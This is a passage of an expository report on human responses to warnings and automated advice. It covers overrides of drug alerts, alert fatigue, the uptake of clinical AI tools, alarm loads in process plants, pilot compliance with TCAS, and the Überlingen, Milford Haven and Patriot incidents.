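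The overrides of kidney alerts that reviewers accepted mostly involved patients whose kidney function had dipped briefly or was close to the limit. Prescribers usually justified an override by saying that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but reviewers judged only about a third of these overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate was 36 percent for renewals and 5 percent for new prescriptions, where the prescriber had less experience of the drug in that patient.

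Prescribers who overrode alerts most often were only slightly worse than the others at choosing which ones to override. Reviewers judged 28 percent of their overrides of kidney alerts appropriate, compared with 32 percent for the other prescribers. The heaviest overriders accounted for a large share of the overrides, but a hospital that retrained only them would still have many inappropriate ones.

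### How reviewers decide that an override was appropriate

Part of the gap between 68 and 29 percent comes from how the reviewers judged overrides. For interaction alerts, Slight and colleagues began with the pair of drugs. A physician and a pharmacist consulted drug databases and classed overrides as inappropriate if the combination raised the risk of certain serious harms, such as seizures or a sharp fall in blood pressure. They accepted some other uses, such as skin creams and eye drops. For kidney alerts, Cho and colleagues began with the patient, examining six months of kidney tests, looking in the chart for evidence supporting the prescriber's reason, and checking whether the patient had already tried a substitute.

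The share of overrides judged appropriate is hard to interpret without knowing the criteria used. Reviewers had accepted 338 interaction overrides, and prescribers carried out the action they had promised, or met a similar test, in 214 of them. Counting only those 214 as appropriate lowers the share from 68 to 43 percent. The systematic review lists another study of outpatient alerts from the same three years, with the same 60 percent override rate for interactions, in which reviewers judged only 12 percent of those overrides appropriate.

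Hindsight can also bias a review, because reviewers can read what happened after the alert. A reviewer who learns that a patient's kidneys later failed may decide that the danger was obvious all along. Hindsight can favor the prescriber too. In 80 of the interaction overrides, the prescriber selected "Other" and typed no explanation. Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of these, but nobody can tell whether the prescriber had it in mind at the time.

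Reviewers in these studies usually agreed with one another, but two people reading the same chart can both be biased by knowing what happened later. One safeguard would be to hide everything recorded after the alert until the reviewers have given their verdict. They would still need the later records to check whether the prescriber monitored the patient as promised.

### Harm after an override

In one intensive care study in the systematic review, there were 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. An *adverse drug event* is harm caused by a medicine, and these counts include both potential and definite events. The gap was widest for kidney alerts, at 30.8 against 0, and narrowest for dose alerts, at 17.6 against 11.1.

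The sixfold difference supports the reviewers' judgments, but it does not prove that the overrides caused the harm. Patients with failing organs set off more serious alerts, have fewer alternative treatments and suffer more complications whatever the doctor prescribes. Hindsight would also widen the gap if a reviewer knew about the harm when judging the override.

At this rate, more than 80 of every 100 inappropriate overrides led to no recorded event. A doctor who overrides good alerts will usually see nothing go wrong, and may conclude that the alerts are useless. Harm also sometimes followed appropriate overrides, so a bad result is weak evidence that an override was a mistake.

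The review recommends preventing prescribers from overriding some of the riskier types of alert, including kidney alerts. In the Boston practices, this rule would also have blocked the 29 percent of kidney overrides that reviewers considered appropriate.

### Two explanations of alert fatigue

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why people stop responding to alerts. The first is overload, in which people have too much information and too little time to pick out what matters. The second is desensitization, in which each alert loses its effect as people get used to seeing it. A hospital should cut the number of useless alerts if the cause is overload, whereas retiring old alerts or changing how they look might help if the cause is desensitization.

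The data came from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centers in and around New York City. Over three and a half years they received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders, such as a note that a patient was due for a vaccine. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year.

The results favored overload. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept each reminder for every additional one they received per visit. A clinician who accepted 20 percent of reminders would be expected to accept about 14 percent with one more per visit. Acceptance was also 10 percent less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference, so the burden seems to come from the alerts and the complexity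 of each visit.

To test for desensitization, the researchers followed six new reminders for at least six months each. Desensitization would have made acceptance peak early and then decline, but this happened with only one reminder, which was to give older patients a flu vaccine. Acceptance of that reminder probably declined because many patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

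This is fairly weak evidence against desensitization. Six reminders are few, and the typical clinician already received more than 4,000 a year, so clinicians may already have been desensitized to a new one in the familiar format. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, where the response rate fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

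The effect of repeats is also hard to interpret, because a reminder that a clinician declines may return at the next visit. Low acceptance can therefore cause repeats as well as result from them. Clinicians overrode 88 percent of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52 percent when they had accepted it.

Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of drug alerts, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall any further, and the drug alert data could not be used to settle the question.

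### Using overrides to find broken alerts

When nearly everyone overrides an alert, the alert may be faulty. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) searched the records of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, for such alerts. They looked at about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff during the first half of 2023, leaving out those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these about 95 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the rest.

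A panel of more than 30 specialists found likely explanations for many of them:

- An alert to check a patient's home medicines appeared if the doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Staff overrode it 99 percent of the time.
- An alert about suicide risk responded to any diagnosis of depression in the patient's history, even if the patient was in the hospital for something else.
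- Several alerts existed to meet regulatory requirements, and staff dismissed them even though they worked as designed.

One alert, which warned that a patient lacked the right infection precautions, rose sharply in April 2023. The panel didn't recognize it, and technicians found no error in its logic. Interviews revealed that the hospital had just ended universal masking for COVID-19. The alert had originally served infection-control administrators, but a later change made it interrupt bedside nurses. Nurses at the site with the most overrides considered the task outside their role. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently to the administrators instead.

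The log showed where to look, but finding the cause required interviews. A high override rate can mean that an alert is broken, that it reaches the wrong person, or that staff are ignoring good advice, as they often did with the kidney alerts in Boston. A hospital that switched off every frequently overridden alert would therefore lose some useful ones. This method also misses alerts that fail to appear, because staff have nothing to override.

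### Warnings from AI systems

AI-based warnings have some of the same problems as simple alarms. The best-known case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a maker of hospital software, supplied it to hundreds of American hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model gave warnings in 18 percent of stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of all stays, 12 percent of those with a warning and about 5 percent of those without one.

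A doctor might still check every flagged patient, since untreated sepsis can kill, but would have little reason to relax when the model raised no alert. Epic released a redesigned version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures describe the older model, but they are still a good reason for each hospital to test a system on its own patients before deciding how far to trust it.

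An AI assistant can't help doctors who don't use it, even if its advice is accurate. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, an assistant that uses several large language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two emergency units, only one of which had the assistant. Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, yet doctors' use of the system fell from 68 to 30 percent over the study.

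The odds of a doctor opening the assistant also fell by 28 percent with each hour of a shift. A doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21 percent chance four hours later. The odds were about three times as high when the case involved a radiology consultation.

Yesil attributes the decline during shifts to fatigue. Other causes are possible, because doctors may see different patients late in a shift or have less time before handing them over. The decline over four weeks could also have come from the novelty wearing off.

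Leaving the assistant closed is disuse rather than overriding, because the doctor never sees its advice. A hospital that counted only how often doctors rejected the advice they saw would miss most of the problem in this trial. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* names disruption of work, lack of trust and alert fatigue as reasons clinicians make little use of many such systems in emergency and intensive care.

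Low use may also explain why the trial found little benefit. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took about 9 minutes less with the assistant, a difference that could be due to chance. In Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), the developers of a system with the same name at a hospital in Haifa claimed larger reductions of an hour in the time to admit patients and 25 minutes in the wait for specialists. The report gives no comparison group for these figures, so other changes at the hospital could account for them.

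### What a dismissed alert leaves unknown

A log records that someone dismissed an alert, but not whether they read it. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). Some said they clicked through alerts automatically. Others recognized a familiar alert from its title or color and felt they could safely dismiss it without reading the rest. Both habits produce quick overrides that look the same in a log. Slow overrides are equally ambiguous, because the doctor may have been thinking carefully, struggling with confusing wording or answering the phone.

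The interviews also offer some evidence that desensitization does occur. Several doctors said they became complacent as alerts grew familiar, and one said the complacency returned some time after a mistake had made them more careful. These are recollections from a small group, but they describe individual experiences that average acceptance rates can hide.

An alert can also influence a doctor who overrides it. Some of the junior doctors found alerts useful as prompts even though they usually dismissed them. A doctor might keep the original prescription but order a blood test they would otherwise have forgotten. The log would record this as an override, and an auditor would see the benefit only by checking the chart.

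Audible alarms leave even less evidence of whether staff noticed them. Drew and colleagues describe a death in an American hospital, publicized in 2010, in which several low heart rate alarms sounded before the patient's cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. The monitor's record could show that the alarms had gone off, but not whether staff failed to notice them or noticed and forgot.

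The Boston audits also reviewed only overrides. If a doctor gave up a suitable drug because of a wrong alert, the alert was logged as accepted and no reviewer looked at it. These audits can therefore estimate how often prescribers rejected good advice, but not how often they followed bad advice.

A log also can't show what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. A patient who bleeds after an override might have bled on the alternative drug too, and a good outcome may be luck. To measure an alert's effect, a hospital needs a randomly chosen comparison group whose doctors don't see the alert, as in the simulated consultations in Madrid.

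## Control-room and transport records of alarms and advisories

Factories and airlines also keep records of warnings. A plant's alarm log resembles a hospital's, but a radar track shows how an aircraft moved after an advisory, so researchers can tell whether the pilot followed it fully, weakly or not at all. The recorded warnings range from alarms that sound every minute or so to advisories that a pilot may receive once in ten years.

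### Alarm rates in process plants

In early control rooms, every alarm needed its own wiring and a light on a crowded panel, so engineers often had to remove an old alarm to add a new one. In the 1980s, digital control systems let engineers add an alarm by typing in a value. Many installers set two alarms on every measurement out of habit, one near the top of its range and one near the bottom.

Plants measure alarm load by counting how many alarms reach each operator in ten minutes. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 set similar benchmarks: an average of one alarm per ten minutes is acceptable, and two is about the most an operator can manage. Under ISA-18.2, an *alarm flood* begins when more than ten alarms arrive within ten minutes, and a plant should spend less than 1 percent of its time in floods. *Standing alarms*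 stay on for a day or more and clutter the list where new alarms appear. ISA-18.2 sets a target of fewer than five on any day.

Many plants have far exceeded these limits. A cross-industry comparison from the 2000s, which alarm engineers often reproduce, gives averages of 6 alarms per ten minutes in oil and gas, 8 in power generation and 9 in petrochemicals. Peaks ranged from 180 to 350 alarms per ten minutes, and the average number of standing alarms ranged from 50 to 100.

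Suppose an operator needs three minutes to understand an alarm and act on it. One alarm every ten minutes then takes up 30 percent of the operator's time. Nine would require 27 minutes of work every ten minutes, so the operator has to ignore most of them or silence them without investigating. This is the overload explanation of alarm fatigue, and it applies even if every alarm is true.

A plant can also meet the benchmark of one alarm per ten minutes on average and still have a flood of alarms. A day has 144 ten-minute periods, so a plant with 144 alarms in one burst and none for the rest of the day meets the benchmark. Such bursts usually come when something has gone wrong and the operator most needs to know which alarm matters. Before the 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, 275 alarms sounded in 11 minutes.

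### Removing alarms that need no action

The standard remedy is *rationalization*, in which operators and engineers review every alarm in the system. For each one, they write down what causes it, what the operator should do, what happens if nobody acts and how long the operator has. They keep the alarm only if it has a defined action and enough time to take it. The review leads to several kinds of change:

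- If the operator has nothing to do, the alarm becomes an entry in a log.
- If the operator has too little time, engineers replace the alarm with an automatic shutdown.
- If several alarms call for the same action, the plant keeps the one that gives the best warning.
- If an alarm is meaningless in some states, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is switched off, the software suppresses it in those states.

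A few faulty alarms often produce much of the total. A reading that hovers around its setpoint can trigger the same alarm hundreds of times a day, and engineers can stop this by requiring the reading to fall well below the setpoint before the alarm resets. Suppose an operator gets 1,300 alarms a day, or 9 per ten minutes. If ten such alarms account for 800 of them and messages that need no action account for another 300, eliminating both leaves 200 a day, or 1.4 per ten minutes.

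A lower alarm count does not prove that operators respond better, because turning alarms into log entries lowers the count even if operators were already ignoring them. To find out whether rationalization made it safer, a plant has to measure how quickly and correctly operators respond to the remaining alarms, preferably during upsets. The review can also remove an alarm that would have helped in a situation the team did not foresee.

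### How TCAS warns a pilot

Collision avoidance in aircraft already follows the principle that each alarm should have one defined action. TCAS first gives a traffic advisory to warn the crew about a nearby aircraft, then a resolution advisory if the danger grows. Both depend mainly on the estimated time to closest approach. *OpenSky Report 2019* (Schäfer, Olive and colleagues, 2019) gives the threshold for a traffic advisory between 5,000 and 10,000 feet as 40 seconds. The other aircraft turns amber on the display and a voice calls "traffic". Pilots may not maneuver on this warning alone. According to *ACAS Bulletin 19*, they must keep to the controller's clearance and ask the controller if in doubt.

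The resolution advisory typically follows at about 25 seconds, according to *dump1030* (2023). It may be an instruction to climb, descend, level off or avoid certain vertical speeds. TCAS reassesses the encounter every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction. Its timing assumes that the pilot reacts within 5 seconds and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of the force of gravity.

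### How often pilots follow TCAS

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined a year of radar data from western and central Europe for EUROCONTROL. Aircraft transmit their resolution advisories to the ground, so the researchers could compare each instruction with the aircraft's movement. They found 1,256 initial advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one per 7,200 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every ten years. Advisories may be getting more common in some places. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) says that reports in Switzerland have been more frequent since 2022.

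Michalski and Drozdowski first scored pilots strictly, by whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory. They found that pilots followed 38 percent of the advisories, responded too weakly to 24 percent and flew the opposite way in 34 percent. Many of the pilots in the last group were probably just slow to change vertical speed. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS tells the pilot to level off. A pilot who reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates exactly as TCAS assumes will still be descending at about 550 feet per minute at 8 seconds, which the strict method can count as flying the opposite way.

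The second method allowed for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change its climb or descent rate. It counted a response as opposite only if the aircraft had changed its vertical speed in the wrong direction.

| Response after 8 seconds | Told to climb or descend (270) | Told to level off (624) | All (894) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 31% | 65% | 55% |
| Too weak | 39% | 28% | 31% |
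| No response | 23% | 2% | 9% |
| Opposite | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Excessive | 3% | 4% | 4% |

Changing the method reduces the measured share of opposite responses from about a third to 1 percent. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, suggests that recordings from the aircraft may be needed to determine which method is better. The radar updated only about every four seconds, so the timing of each response is uncertain.

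Older figures need the same caution. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier EUROCONTROL study in which pilots failed to take the correct action in about 25 percent of cases, and in 36 percent for follow-up advisories. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites a study in which 64 percent of responses were in the right direction but too slow or too gentle, and 23 percent were in the opposite direction. The differences may reflect how researchers scored the responses as much as what pilots did.

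Pilots report following advisories more often than the radar data show. In a EUROCONTROL and airline industry survey of 3,800 pilots, summarized in *TCAS RA Not Followed*, pilots said that 15 percent of advisories had not been followed. Pilots who responded weakly may remember having complied, which could explain much of the gap with the radar data. The most common reason pilots gave for not following an advisory, in 45 percent of cases, was that they could see the other aircraft.

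The radar data suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Compliance did not improve at higher altitudes, where aircraft close on each other faster and pilots are less likely to see other traffic. Above about 29,000 feet, pilots fully followed only 4 of 28 instructions to climb, as counted by the strict method.

### American records and unnecessary advisories

A much larger American study also found that pilots often did not comply. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, analyzed 80,955 encounters near large airports that began with an instruction to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the instructed rate is 1,500. By this lenient test, pilots complied 56 percent of the time.

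Compliance was 29 percent when the advisory reversed the aircraft's vertical direction, which implies about 71 percent when it did not. Compliance with a reversal fell to 7 percent when the aircraft were also approaching parallel runways. Almost all of these advisories were instructions to climb during descent, so complying meant abandoning the landing. Pilots can often see the other aircraft, and TCAS is prone to issuing unnecessary advisories during these approaches.

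American rules let a crew decline an advisory if they have definitely seen the aircraft that triggered it and can stay clear of it, so some of this noncompliance was allowed. Much of it was probably also harmless. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51 percent of American resolution advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. A pilot who ignores one of these advisories usually sees nothing go wrong, as did the doctors who overrode good drug alerts.

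Under the threshold rule, however, this is a poor reason to ignore advisories in general, because a needless climb does far less harm than a collision. A pilot needs strong evidence that a particular advisory is unnecessary before ignoring it.

Londner and Moss applied their estimates of pilot compliance to almost four million simulated encounters, none of them on parallel approaches. The encounters that would have been most dangerous without TCAS tended to be those where pilots were less likely to respond. A safety study that assumes the same average compliance in every encounter would therefore underestimate the risk of collision.

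The European data support the same conclusion, although they include few close encounters. In 38 encounters where TCAS told the pilot to climb or descend, the aircraft passed an average of about 450 feet apart vertically when the pilot followed the advisory, 310 feet when the response was too weak and 230 feet when the pilot flew the opposite way. Under the strict scoring used, only five of the pilots followed the advisory. Advisories to level off showed no such pattern, probably because many of the aircraft were already due to level off 1,000 feet apart.

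Crews can also miss advice because TCAS is in the wrong mode or not working. Michalski and Drozdowski found that 0.6 percent of airline flights over 14 days had TCAS set to give only traffic advisories, mostly because the crew had apparently chosen the wrong mode. Another 1.4 percent had no working TCAS. The compliance figures exclude these flights because their crews could not have received a resolution advisory.

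Manufacturers have tried to reduce unnecessary advisories, much as plants do through rationalization. Airbus offers one function that prevents some resolution advisories in crowded airspace and another that helps crews fly the rest. FlightGlobal reports that ACAS Xa, a newer collision-avoidance system, uses a statistical model to predict the other aircraft's path and filters out many advisories when the risk is low. Removing needless advisories would make the remaining ones more credible, but the records above do not show whether pilots would then comply more often.

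### Controllers and false conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers have their own warning system, which alerts them when two aircraft on the radar screen may come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) notes that some collisions have been partly blamed on controllers who had grown used to false alerts. The researchers expected to find a cry-wolf effect where false alerts were common.

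*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* describes radar tracks from around 497 alerts at five American control facilities. Of these alerts, 47 percent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often.

One reason may be that controllers do not depend on the alert. They were already watching the aircraft and often acted before the alert sounded. Someone who can already see the hazard can treat the alert as a second opinion, dismissing false alerts without missing true ones. The drone pilots in the laboratory, by contrast, had to look away from another task to check an alert.

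However, the comparison between facilities is fairly weak evidence. It rests on only five false-alert rates, one per facility, and the facilities may have differed in traffic, staffing and airspace. A busy facility might have both more false alerts and more experienced controllers, whose skill could hide a cry-wolf effect. The finding also applies only to the range of false-alert rates in the study, so it does not show that controllers would tolerate a system in which nine in ten alerts were false, as nurses do with heart monitors.

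### Alarms that drivers can understand

Some needless alarms do more damage than others. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) distinguishes a *false alarm*, which seems random to the driver, from an *unnecessary alarm*, whose cause the driver can see but which calls for no action. For example, an alarm about a car that edges into the lane and then moves back is unnecessary.

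Sixty-four drivers spent about 27 minutes in a simulator at 35 miles per hour. Each encountered 12 harmless traffic events and 5 dangerous ones. One group had no warning system, and a second had one that sounded only for the dangerous events. The third and fourth groups' systems sounded for the dangerous events but also gave 12 extra alarms. The third group's extra alarms coincided with the harmless events, while the fourth group's came at moments unrelated to those events. In the last two groups, only 5 of 17 alarms, or 29 percent, signaled real danger.

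Drivers braked after 82 percent of the unnecessary alarms and 35 percent of the false ones. They slowed by about 7.5 miles per hour after unnecessary alarms and half a mile per hour after false ones. Some of this difference came from the traffic, since a car intruding into the lane makes people brake with or without an alarm. But drivers who got unnecessary alarms braked more often at these events than drivers in any other group, so the alarms also increased braking.

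The alarms also affected how drivers responded to four of the real dangers. Drivers who had heard unnecessary alarms braked more often than those in any other group. Drivers who had heard false alarms slowed less than those with an accurate system and more often had to swerve. On average, drivers rated their trust in the system with false alarms at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the system with unnecessary alarms and 3.3 for the accurate one.

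Positive predictive value alone cannot explain this result, because it was the same for both imperfect systems. A driver learns from an unnecessary alarm that the system has detected a real car and what kind of movement triggers it, but learns from a false alarm only that the system can be wrong. Users of AI systems whose errors have no visible cause may therefore lose trust faster than expected from the error rate alone.

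Higher compliance had a drawback, since a driver who brakes for harmless events may be hit from behind. The experiment also did not show that any of the systems prevented crashes. Collisions were rare and about equally common in every group, and the type of system made no clear difference in the fifth danger, where a parked car pulled out suddenly. Even a system with many false alarms had some value, because distracted drivers who had one took their foot off the accelerator sooner than distracted drivers with no system.

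The drivers with imperfect systems also heard about one alarm per mile, whereas a field test on the road that Lees and Lee cite recorded one per 100 miles, a little under half of them false. Drivers who hear an alarm only every few days might forgive the false ones or fail to learn what triggers the alarms.

### Whether rare, rehearsed advisories get more compliance

These systems differ in almost everything that might affect how people respond:

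| | Frequency | Share of warnings that are needed | Time to act | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process alarms | 6 to 9 per ten minutes in the comparison above | Varies by alarm | Often minutes | Different action for each alarm |
| Resolution advisories | About 1 per 7,200 flight hours in Europe | About half in the US, counting those without 500 feet of vertical separation | About 25 seconds, with 5 to react | Simulator training, one instruction at a time |
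| Controllers' conflict alerts | Not reported per hour | 53% | Often enough to act before the alert | Professional training in spotting conflicts |
| Car collision warnings | About 1 per 100 miles in a field test | Slightly over half in the field test | A few seconds | Usually none |

Rarity and a single clear instruction are not enough to ensure a full response to an advisory. Of the warnings in the table, resolution advisories come closest to being rare, rehearsed and tied to one action, yet European pilots fully followed only 55 percent of them. If weak and excessive responses also count, compliance was 90 percent overall but only 73 percent for instructions to climb or descend.

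Pilots' training may be less thorough than the rules suggest. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that training covers some of the rarer and more demanding maneuvers, such as climbing through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30 percent of the time. But among pilots involved in events where an advisory was not followed, only about 5 percent said they had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Most had some training, although it may not have covered the maneuver they needed.

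People's own view of the situation seems to matter more. Pilots complied more when the advisory did not reverse their flight path, controllers had often begun to act before the alert, and drivers braked more when they could see what had set off the alarm. In each case, the warning agreed with what the person already saw or intended, so high compliance is weak evidence of whether people will defer when a warning contradicts them.

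In both the European and the American data, some of the apparent compliance required no action, because a pilot who was already climbing fast enough when told to climb counted as following the advisory. This problem does not arise for aircraft in level flight, which have to start climbing or descending to count. In the European data, 38 level aircraft were told to climb or descend. Two followed the instruction fully, 11 responded weakly, 24 did not respond and one went the wrong way. The numbers are small, and Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the pilots' reasons, so some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged correctly that it would miss them.

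## Accident investigations where advice was wrongly ignored or wrongly followed

A radar track can show that a pilot flew against an advisory, but not why. After a serious accident, investigators also have voice recordings, instrument data, manuals and interviews, so they can often work out what people knew at each moment. Their reports describe a crew that overrode a correct advisory, operators who could not find the alarms that mattered, soldiers who followed a wrong classification, and pilots who could not stop an automatic system.

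### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft bound for Brussels were flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both while also guiding a late Airbus from a second workstation with a different radio frequency. His colleague had gone to rest, which management had tolerated on quiet nights for years. Technicians working on the system had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone.

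Both aircraft had TCAS, the collision-avoidance system described earlier. The BFU, Germany's air accident bureau, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
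| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | The pilot begins to descend. TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend". The pilot complies |
| 33 | The copilot points out the advisory. The captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent". The pilot complies |
| 13 | | The crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
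| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb". The descent continues | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board | |

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than two minutes and had seen its lights, but they could not judge its height or path by eye in the dark. The controller's instruction to descend came before the TCAS advisory and matched what they expected to have to do. The BFU believed they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. The copilot who questioned the descent was sitting behind the pilots and had no duties on that flight, while the captain was an instructor and the airline's chief pilot.

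The captain may have trusted controllers more than TCAS, or may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction. The investigators could not tell which. He had never received a real resolution advisory, and his airline had no simulator where he could practice responding to one. The Boeing's pilots had practiced in a simulator, but their exercises never included an advisory that contradicted a controller.

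The controller also had poorer information than TCAS. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing descending until 8 seconds before the collision. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left, so the captain searched the wrong part of the sky.

The written rules did not settle which source had priority:

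- The Tupolev's flight manual called the controller's instructions and visual lookout the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS an additional one. Elsewhere, it prohibited maneuvers contrary to a TCAS advisory.
- The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance.
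- One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization left pilots free to use their "best judgement". Another warned against maneuvering opposite to an advisory, but it appeared in a volume of mainly technical specifications.

Simulations showed that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. TCAS can reverse its instructions when one crew does the opposite, but the version on board required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending at almost the same altitude, so TCAS did not reverse its instructions. A modification that engineers had already developed would have triggered a reversal.

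The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against the advisory as immediate causes. It also blamed the contradictory regulations and the staffing in Zurich. It recommended that pilots follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. It accepted that the pilot should have the final decision in principle, but argued that in this situation the pilot has no better basis for that decision than TCAS.

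### Milford Haven, 1994

Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven had hours to act before the explosion. A lightning storm on the morning of 24 July 1994 started a fire and disrupted several units. Staff shut most of them down but kept trying to run the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours after the storm, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

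The control system showed a liquid outlet valve on one of the unit's vessels as open when it was shut. The vessel filled, and the excess went into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. A drum there overfilled, and the gas rushing through it drove liquid into a corroded outlet pipe, which broke. The refinery had earlier reduced the capacity of the drum's emptying system without properly assessing the consequences.

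The operators accepted a wrong indication while missing many correct ones. In the last 11 minutes they received 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. Alarm priorities gave little help, because the system displayed 87 percent of its 2,040 alarms as high priority. Calling the missed alarms overrides would be misleading, since an operator who can't find an alarm has not decided to reject it.

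Comparing the liquid flow into and out of the vessel would have exposed the false valve reading. But the control screens gave no adequate overview of the process, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The report's summary also says staff should have shut the unit down instead of trying to keep it running.

That decision did not require finding the right alarm. If operators still cannot explain what a plant is doing after several hours, they already have evidence that something is wrong. Under the threshold rule, a fairly low probability of an explosion justifies a costly shutdown, so a plant can set a time limit in advance for restoring normal operation.

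### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defense system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot also wrongly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

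The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British military board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they could not see the wider air picture that other units had. They fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

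The board found that the criteria for this classification covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, when they should have covered only the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had also not focused on recognizing false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But a crew that believed a missile was heading for its radar would have found waiting much less attractive.

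Patriot units saw far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles, so even a very low error rate could make a large share of their engagements mistaken. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, giving Patriot units possibly millions of sightings of friendly aircraft. If there were two million sightings and the system misclassified one in a million, it would produce two false targets. The Patriots engaged about nine real missiles, so engaging both false targets would make about 18 percent of all engagements mistaken. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same figure for the war.

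An 82 percent success rate against ballistic missiles was little help in judging the Tornado, because it did not show how often the computer was right when it classified a target as an anti-radiation missile.

The soldiers had little preparation for questioning the computer. MIT Technology Review quotes the Board's finding that the operating protocol was "largely automatic". *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) covers an Army briefing which said that control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of skill loss twenty years earlier.

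The Board wanted operators to play a larger part in choosing targets. SpaceNews reports that the Board also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine data from different sensors. The Tornado case suggests that those problems matter at least as much as the operators' role, because the crew did decide to fire and still had no good way to discover the error. The Army laboratory's recommendations, reproduced in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, accordingly called for greater crew expertise as well as more effective operator control.

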